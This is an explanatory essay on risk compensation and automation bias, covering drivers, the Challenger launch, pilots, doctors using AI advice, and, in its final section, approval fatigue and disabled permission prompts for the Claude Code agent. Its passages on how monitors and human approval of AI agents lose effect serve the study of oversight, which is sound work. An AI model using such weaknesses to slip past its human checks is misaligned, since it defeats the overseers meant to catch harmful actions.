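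His examples show that drivers do react to their surroundings. In New South Wales, cars went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 centimetres of lane width. In Finland, researchers put reflector posts along 548 kilometres of randomly chosen road and left another 586 kilometres without them. Drivers went faster at night on the roads with posts, and there was no sign that the accident rate fell. When Sweden and Iceland switched to driving on the right, serious accidents dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier trend once drivers found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. But a change in speed does not show that drivers cancelled the whole benefit, and the Swedish and Icelandic figures would look the same if people were simply more careful when frightened.

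The long-run record is hard to reconcile with the theory. Evans notes that American road deaths per unit of distance were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. For the risk per hour to have stayed the same, drivers in 1988 would have had to travel about ten times as fast as drivers in 1921. Wilde replied that deaths per head had shown no downward trend, because people drove so much more. But American deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18% over the following decade.

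Wilde could answer that the target had fallen, as he said it had in periods of high unemployment. This makes the theory hard to refute, because if the only evidence of people's target is the accident rate, the theory can explain any accident rate. Evans complained that the theory had become a "moving nebulous target", and compared the debate to one about whether the earth is flat. The fourth step is also doubtful, because most drivers crash too rarely to notice that their risk has changed by a tenth.

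Psychologists have tried to measure how much risk people accept separately from their accidents. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* describes one test in which people view 24 traffic scenes and press a key when a manoeuvre becomes too dangerous to attempt. Such a test can show that some drivers accept more risk than others, but not that a whole country's accidents return to a fixed level.

Risk compensation can occur even if Wilde's theory is wrong. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes between the two ideas. It found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that the reduced distance offset at most part of the mask's protection.

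### Peltzman's driver

The economist Sam Peltzman explained risk compensation without assuming that people aim for a particular level of risk. In his explanation, drivers weigh the time they save by driving faster against the expected harm from a crash. If a safety device makes crashes less harmful, drivers have less reason to slow down, so they drive faster.

A simple model of this kind, though not Peltzman's own, has a driver choose the speed v that minimises

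a/v + bhv⁴

The first part is the value of the time spent on a trip. The second is the driver's expected harm from crashes, assumed to rise with the fourth power of speed. The constants a and b weight the two parts. If a device cuts the driver's injuries by 20%, h falls from 1 to 0.8. The best speed is proportional to h^(−1/5), so the driver goes 4.6% faster. The driver's expected harm is proportional to h^(1/5) and falls by only 4.4%, because the driver uses most of the device's benefit to shorten the trip. Pedestrians, whom the device does not protect, face about 20% more risk.

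The device never leaves this driver worse off, so any net harm falls on others. But Evans doubted that people drive this way. He pointed out that drivers wait for slow lifts and stroll to their cars, so they are unlikely to accept a greater chance of death to save a few seconds on the road.

Peltzman tested his theory on the car safety rules that the US government introduced in the 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* says they required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number he projected from earlier trends, and concluded that drivers' behaviour had offset almost all of the benefit. He found that the rules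 had saved some people in cars but had led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

Other researchers criticized both Peltzman's data and his method. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. It also found that his conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, used data Peltzman had left out to argue that the standards were saving lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the devices' engineering benefit far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

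Similar methods thus gave offsets ranging from nearly complete to nearly zero, and Peltzman's estimate is now the outlier. National trends are a weak test because so much else changes from year to year.

### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

A trial in Munich avoided this problem by randomly assigning drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. They had done well on test tracks, and one forecast was that fitting them to every German car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* tested Wilde's prediction that they would make no difference, using accident records from 1981 to 1983 and studies of driving behaviour and attitudes from 1985 and 1986.

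The taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer accidents of some kinds and more of others, but the total number did not change. The researchers identified six ways drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in certain conditions.

Wilde took this as support for the view that riskier driving cancels the brakes' whole safety benefit. Evans thought it cancels only part of the benefit, because the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so total harm probably fell. An effect this small is also hard to detect by counting accidents. Researchers need about 2,800 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two equal groups, so a trial with fewer could easily miss a real benefit.

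Evans and a colleague, Robert Herman, measured an offset more directly in an experiment. Drivers waiting at a junction on a private road had to judge the last moment they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. When the engine was set to give more power, they could have crossed with 0.50 seconds more to spare, but they used up 0.37 seconds of that, about three-quarters, by accepting smaller gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tyres likewise took a bend faster than drivers without them, but were still less likely to skid.

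### Seat belts

Seat belts are a good test of Peltzman's theory because American states made them compulsory in different years, which lets researchers compare states with and without a law at the same time. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government estimated, and found no significant evidence that they made people drive more dangerously.

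*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in vehicles by 5 to 9%. If belted drivers had become more reckless, pedestrian and cyclist deaths should have risen, but in most versions of the analysis they did not. When the researchers gave more weight to states with more people, however, three of four versions linked the move from a weaker law to a stricter one with more deaths outside vehicles.

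Some researchers question whether the offset is small. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, note that the estimated reduction in deaths from wearing a seat belt is 40 to 60% when based on crash tests and police reports, but around 10% when based on comparisons between states. They attribute the gap partly to methods that ignore how drivers respond. Data drawn only from crashes would not show whether belts made people crash more often.

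That criticism of crash data is sound, but the gap does not measure risk compensation. The larger figure is the benefit to a person who starts wearing a belt, but a law persuades only some people to start. Suppose belts cut the risk of death by 45% and a law raises the share of people in cars who wear them from 50% to 65%. Deaths in cars should fall by about 9%, even if nobody drives differently.

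Direct observation of drivers has given mixed results. Wilde cites a 1994 experiment in which people who normally refused to wear seat belts drove faster and closer to the car in front when made to wear them. Evans cites earlier observations on roads and a test track that found no such change. He put f for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2.

He also suggested that belts and brakes might differ because drivers notice improved brakes every time they slow down, while a belt matters only in a crash they do not expect to have. He knew of no case in which drivers had measurably changed their behaviour in response to a safety change they could not see. If he is right, the safeguards that people notice while doing a task are the most likely to lose part of their benefit.

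### Helmets, medicine caps and painted crossings

Evidence that people overcompensate, so that a safeguard causes net harm, is much rarer. Bicycle helmets are often said to have this effect. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) describes an experiment in which people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in the experiment and the researchers presented it only as part of the eye tracker. However, the experiment involved no cycling. A 2019 review led by Mahsa Esmaeilikia examined 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen found no support for risk compensation, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

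In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan gives the example of child-resistant aspirin caps. He writes that laws requiring them led to more child poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. The economist Kip Viscusi had made a similar argument in 1984 and called this kind of response a lulling effect. However, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated in the 1990s that child-resistant packaging had prevented more than 700 deaths from aspirin and prescription drugs alone. Some parents may well have become careless, but that estimate points to a large net benefit.

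Painted pedestrian crossings are a stronger case. Evans describes a five-year American study of 400 marked crossings and 400 unmarked ones. Cars hit 177 people on the marked crossings, killing 18, and 31 people on the unmarked ones, killing three. More people used the marked crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans thought the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. The marked crossings were not chosen at random, though, so the places or the people using them may also have differed.

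Limited evidence suggests that people also take more risks at work when they feel protected. Klick and Stratmann (2003), in *Offsetting Behavior in the Workplace*, found that more safety inspections led to higher death rates in major American industries during the 1990s. Inspectors tend to visit the most dangerous workplaces, which would produce that pattern by itself. Klick and Stratmann used a statistical method meant to remove this effect, so their conclusion depends on how well that method worked.

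### The second O-ring on Challenger

Sagan argued that organisations overcompensate too. His main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup to the first.

The night before the launch was unusually cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold made the rings less resilient. Four senior managers at the company at first supported a delay. According to Sagan, all four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had affected both rings, but the managers reasoned, as one later explained, that if the engineers were right and the first ring was slow to seal, "the secondary O-ring would seat".

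Two other explanations are better known. One, a theme of the official inquiry, is that production pressure led officials to bend the safety rules to keep the launch on schedule. Sagan objected that they knew about the cold and had spent the evening analysing it as the rules required. The other is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. She argued that NASA's procedures for deciding which risks were acceptable had led it to treat risky conditions as normal until somebody proved them unsafe, which the engineers lacked the data to do. Sagan replied that this does not explain why nobody insisted on waiting until the afternoon, when the weather would probably have been warmer. He argued that nobody insisted because they trusted the backup.

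These explanations can all be partly true, since a manager under pressure to launch has a reason to find a backup reassuring. The managers gave their accounts after the disaster, when they had a motive to make their decision sound reasonable. The second ring was a poor reason for confidence even in warm weather. In 1982 NASA stopped classifying the joint as redundant because the second ring might not seal once the joint was under pressure, but many engineers kept treating the ring as a backup.

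The second ring contributed to the loss of Challenger if the managers would have postponed the launch of a rocket with only one ring. That would not mean that second rings did net harm over the whole shuttle programme. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through the first ring in a different booster joint, and the second ring held.

### Driving with partial automation

Cars that steer and keep their distance automatically, but still need the driver to watch the road, give people a new opportunity to take risks. Insurance Journal (2021) reported a study in which 40 drivers in the Boston area spent four weeks in cars with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down for traffic ahead. The drivers chose higher speeds when using it, and the researchers calculated that this raised their risk of a fatal crash by 10%. The figure came from a statistical model, not from actual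 crashes, and left out any benefit from the system's quicker reactions. The system would have to prevent about 9% of fatal crashes to offset this increase, by the arithmetic at the start of this section.

CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* describes a 2022 survey of people who regularly used systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. These drivers said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unaided.

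Crash records do not show that drivers' extra risk-taking cancels or outweighs the benefits of partial automation, partly because those benefits are hard to find. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, examined Nissan Rogues in 2024. Cars with Nissan's partial automation hit the vehicle in front 62% less often than cars with no crash-avoidance features. But the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where the automation does little, so something else about the cars or their drivers, perhaps better headlights, must have been responsible. The institute's president likened partial automation to conveniences such as power windows or heated seats in CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI Research Sees Little Benefit from Partial Automation in Preventing Crashes* (2024).

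More recent research is more favourable to driver assistance in general. Maheshri and Winston co-authored a 2025 study that compared versions of the same car that received driver-assistance features in different years. They regard it as credible evidence that even low levels of automation reduce accidents and deaths. These features include more than automated steering, so the result does not contradict the institute's finding.

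The response may also depend on the driver. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used a year of national records from Israel and found more speeding tickets among cars with any of three safety systems. The link held only for cars that also had parking tickets, which suggests that people already inclined to break rules react most. The study did not assign the systems at random, so such people may also have been more likely to buy them.

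Transport experts are still worried about misuse of driver-assistance systems. In a July 2026 survey covered by Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026), they ranked it level with distraction by in-car features as the greatest risk to road safety, ahead of mechanical faults. The survey measured opinion, and a company that makes brakes paid for it. Overall, the evidence on partial automation suggests a smaller benefit than drivers may expect, and possibly none, but it does not show net harm.

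### Developers and users of AI

The same reasoning extends to AI. A company might release a more capable model because it trusts its misuse filters, or a user might let an AI agent work unattended because a monitor is watching it. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman writes that adding a second limit detector to a machine makes people willing to go past the first. Applying this to AI is an argument by analogy, and Norman gives no data even for the machines.

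Researchers could test this by giving people the same agent, telling only half of them that a monitor will block harmful actions, and comparing how much access each group grants. A monitor that blocks half of all harmful actions gives no benefit if people who know about it let the agent attempt twice as many, and it does net harm if they let the agent attempt more than that. Evans's observation about brakes and belts suggests also comparing a monitor that regularly interrupts the user's work with one that runs unseen.

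## Why people miss the errors of automated systems

A person who supervises an automated system is a useful backup only if they notice when the system goes wrong. Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of checking it. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. The related term complacency means watching a system too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

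Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning message. When a false fire warning appeared, virtually all of the pilots made a commission error by shutting the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that pilots in similar simulated flights also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared.

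### Why people stop checking

People who check a reliable system learn that their checks rarely find an error. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and each check takes a minute, someone who checks every case will find one error for about every 17 hours of checking. If the system improves to one error in 10,000 cases, finding one will take about 170 hours.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for certain objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. They gave up looking sooner when the objects were rare, even though the objects were no harder to spot.

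The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Some managers tried to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

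Bainbridge also argued that automation takes away the practice operators need. An experienced operator controls a process with a few well-judged adjustments. After a long time watching a computer do it, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation, and by then they are out of practice. They may also not know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

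Companies often install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, much as the Boeing 777's software hid a broken accelerometer for four years. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also thought the most reliable ones might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

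### Two founding experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of complacency in 1993. Volunteers at a simple flight simulator steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in whenever it missed a fault. The system always caught 14 of every 16 faults for some volunteers and 9 of every 16 for others. For the rest, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

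After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its misses, compared with about four-fifths for those whose system's reliability kept changing. Both systems were equally reliable on average, so the difference came from how steady they were. When volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they detected the misses very well with either system. The experiment shows that a busy supervisor can be a much weaker backup than an attentive one. It can't show that automation did net harm, because it compared one kind of automation with another.

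*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight short flights on the simulator that Skitka also used to compare one- and two-person crews. Half had the same kind of imperfect aid as those crews, and the other half had only the gauges and map. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

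| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students expected the aid to make some mistakes. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions. Those who felt they could shift responsibility to the aid still made more errors of both kinds. The aid did not make the work feel easier or improve the students' steering.

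The students with the aid gave more correct responses overall than those without it, according to the totals in Skitka's report to NASA. The abstract of the published paper reports that the students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If they had behaved the same way whatever its error rate, the aid would have lowered their total only if it had been wrong on more than about 20% of events.

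That threshold is rough, partly because the researchers counted any response to an unannounced event, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing it. It also gives every event equal weight, although in a real aircraft one unannounced failure could do more damage than a dozen late radio calls.

### When a person with an aid does worse than a person alone

Whether an aid helps a person find faults depends on how many faults the aid misses and how much less carefully the person looks when using it. Suppose someone working alone misses 5% of faults. With an aid, that person acts on everything it flags but looks less carefully at the rest, and so misses 60% of the faults that the aid misses. If the aid misses 10% of all faults, the two together miss 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%, which is more than the person would miss alone. If the aid misses only 2%, they miss 1.2%, which is much less.

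The table gives the share of faults that get past both, depending on how well the person checks.

| Faults the aid misses | Person checks as well as when alone | Person misses 60% of what the aid misses | Person stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 6% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 3% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2% |

If a person misses a share h of all faults when working alone, and a share r of the faults that an aid misses, the aid does net harm when it misses more than h/r of all faults. In this example, the threshold is 5% divided by 60%, or about 8.3%. In Skitka's experiment, students missed 3% of faults alone and 41% of those the aid missed, so the threshold was about 7%. An aid that misses fewer faults than the person does alone cannot do net harm in this calculation, even if the person stops checking altogether. It can still be much less useful than an engineer would expect.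 Someone who multiplied the aid's 2% miss rate by the person's 5% would predict that one fault in 1,000 gets through, but with a relaxed checker, 12 in 1,000 do.

The calculation assumes that the person catches every fault the aid flags, which is optimistic if people have learned from false alarms to ignore warnings. If the person dismisses just 4% of the real faults flagged by the better aid, the overall miss rate rises from 1.2% to 5.1%, which eliminates the benefit. The calculation also leaves out commission errors. The faults an aid misses may be unusually hard to detect, in which case even an attentive person would miss more than 5% of them.

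### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

Most experiments on wrong advice from large language models now come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's normal recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

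Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning at 84.9% with normal advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with normal advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

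The trial shows that doctors do worse with wrong AI advice than with right advice, and that wrong advice can still mislead them after a 20-hour course. It does not show that they would have done better with no advice, because every group used AI.

Other experiments did include that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Wrong advice therefore does harm when it appears, but an aid's overall effect also depends on how often it is wrong, and researchers choose that rate themselves when they plant errors in half the cases.

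The balance of benefit and harm looks better when error rates are more realistic. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (about 2%). Using it turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in 32 observations (0.6%), but diagnoses improved more often than they worsened.

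#### Citations that seem to support the answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what persuades doctors to accept a wrong answer. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each question on their own, they saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA and the medical sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

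The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the assistant, CORA, did far more good than harm. But their resistance to bad advice depended heavily on whether they thought the cited sources supported it. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

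Those are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A doctor who had already decided to switch may have read the sources more generously. Even so, the result is worrying, because citations are supposed to make an answer easier to check. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors who rated it found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. People learn to trust a signal that is usually right, which makes the 7% of supported answers that were wrong harder to catch.

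#### Experience as a defence

Experienced people resist wrong advice better, but not reliably. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
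|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors with help weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the result would be the same if they had mostly ignored the chatbot.

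### Whether doctors lose their skills

Bainbridge's warning about lost practice had little direct evidence in medicine until 2025. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such a system did without it.

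Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 and used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 highly experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If AI caused that fall, it did so within a few months.

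This was an observational study of existing records, with no clinics without AI for comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, although they included more men, who have more adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods.

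In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They planned their trial in advance and followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

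| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. This conflicts with the Polish result less than it seems to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, while the Polish figures point to a fall of between 11% and 47%. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, which reviews a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials, the smallest growths account for most of the extra adenomas found with AI. If doctors stopped looking for tiny growths, the effect might appear in the Polish figures but not in the Norwegian ones.

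If the Polish loss is real, part of the gain in trials that favour AI could come from doctors performing worse without it, where the same doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points in 20 of these trials. Suppose AI adds 8.1 points to the lower Polish figure, so that doctors find adenomas in 30.5% of patients with AI and 22.4% without. The clinic would then beat its original 28.4% only if it used AI for more than about three-quarters of examinations. If AI instead adds the 8.1 points to the original figure, the break-even share is about 43%. Below that level, the clinic would find adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it introduced AI, because its doctors would do worse in examinations without it.

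*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. It also takes up her worry about later generations of operators. Doctors in both colonoscopy studies had learned to do the examination without AI, but someone who has always had an agent write their code may never learn enough to see what is wrong with it. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from self-reports and other kinds of automation.

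### When relying on an aid is reasonable

Some researchers doubt that missing an automated aid's errors is evidence of bias. A person with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, so even an ideal supervisor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. The psychologist Neville Moray argued in the early 2000s that people are complacent only if they check less often than an ideal supervisor would, a rate most experimenters had never worked out.

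Suppose one case in 100 has a fault, and an automated aid catches 90% of faults without giving false alarms. When the aid flags nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 1% to about 0.1%. A busy person is right to spend less time on these cases, but will miss some of the faults that the aid missed.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) made a related objection to the word "over-reliance", arguing that it misdescribes the many ways a computer's output can affect a decision and so leads managers to choose remedies that may not work. A manager who thinks staff rely too much on an aid will usually order more training or stricter procedures. Neither helps much if, for example, the aid has drawn a person's eyes away from the part of an image it failed to mark.

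People also ignore good advice, which researchers call disuse. In the dermatology study, doctors whose own answer was wrong rejected CORA's correct one in 61 of 171 cases. Judging from the published counts, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored five points higher by accepting all its answers. Having doctors check CORA's advice preserved 31 right answers that it would have changed, but the harm included the 61 wrong answers they kept. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) likewise found that doctors made both mistakes with one AI model, trusting its wrong output 67 times and distrusting its correct output 37 times.

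The trials summarised in *AI Consilium* are consistent with this. In 2024, giving doctors GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did very well alone. In later trials, doctors with AI beat doctors with conventional resources, but they did not reliably beat the AI alone. Automation bias explains only part of why doctors with AI sometimes did worse than the AI alone, since distrust of the AI also contributes.

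Remedies are hard to judge because a warning that makes people reject wrong advice more often may also make them reject correct advice more often. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests should always measure both effects together.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Inserting test faults directly addresses the problem of rare events. Airport X-ray machines add images of weapons to pictures of real luggage, and the screener learns immediately afterwards that it was a test. If one bag in a million holds a weapon and the machine adds a false one to every hundredth picture, screeners have a weapon to find many times a day. In 2007 Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets later.

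Bainbridge warned against making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A test fault avoids some of this loss of trust if the operator learns at once that the system has not really failed.

Some evidence also supports including failures in training. In a 2008 experiment led by Elin Bahner, people who had seen an aid give wrong diagnoses during practice later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it might. They still did not check everything they should have. Skitka found that teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People can question a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that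 the aid never announced.

Holding people accountable has reduced errors in some experiments and not in others. Mosier and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In a later experiment by Skitka's group, students who had to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little.

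Asking people to decide before they see the advice gives them an answer of their own to compare with the aid's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but it does not eliminate it. The dermatologists had all written down their own answers first, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct ones when CORA was wrong but a source seemed to support it. Deciding first also uses up much of the time that an aid is meant to save.

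An AI's explanations do not reliably help people catch its errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a study in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, without making the human-AI team more accurate than when people saw only the answer and a confidence level. Explanations seem to help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A person can quickly confirm a route through a maze if the AI draws it, but a fluent explanation of a diagnosis may take as long to verify as the diagnosis itself.

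A more promising approach is to show people where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red signal for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

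The signal was based on the average rating of three AI models from different families, so it could miss exactly the errors that those models share with ChatGPT. Doctors who get used to a green light may check those cases even less. The trial was too short to show whether that happens, and half its cases contained planted errors, so the signal had far more errors to catch than it would in a clinic.

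No remedy for lost skill has comparable evidence. Yuichi Mori, who helped run both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies rotate the people who supervise AI agents and make sure these supervisors keep doing some of the work themselves.

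## Human approval as a safeguard for AI agents

A coding agent that is about to delete a folder can ask its user first. It shows the proposed command in a prompt and runs it only if the user accepts, so the user has a chance to refuse a harmful command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes human approval as the original default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked users before running commands or changing files. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users who tire of the prompts can switch them off or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes work to set up.

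### Why people approve nearly everything

Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they think harder about plans. But people also reject safe plans because they would rather do the job another way.

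Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

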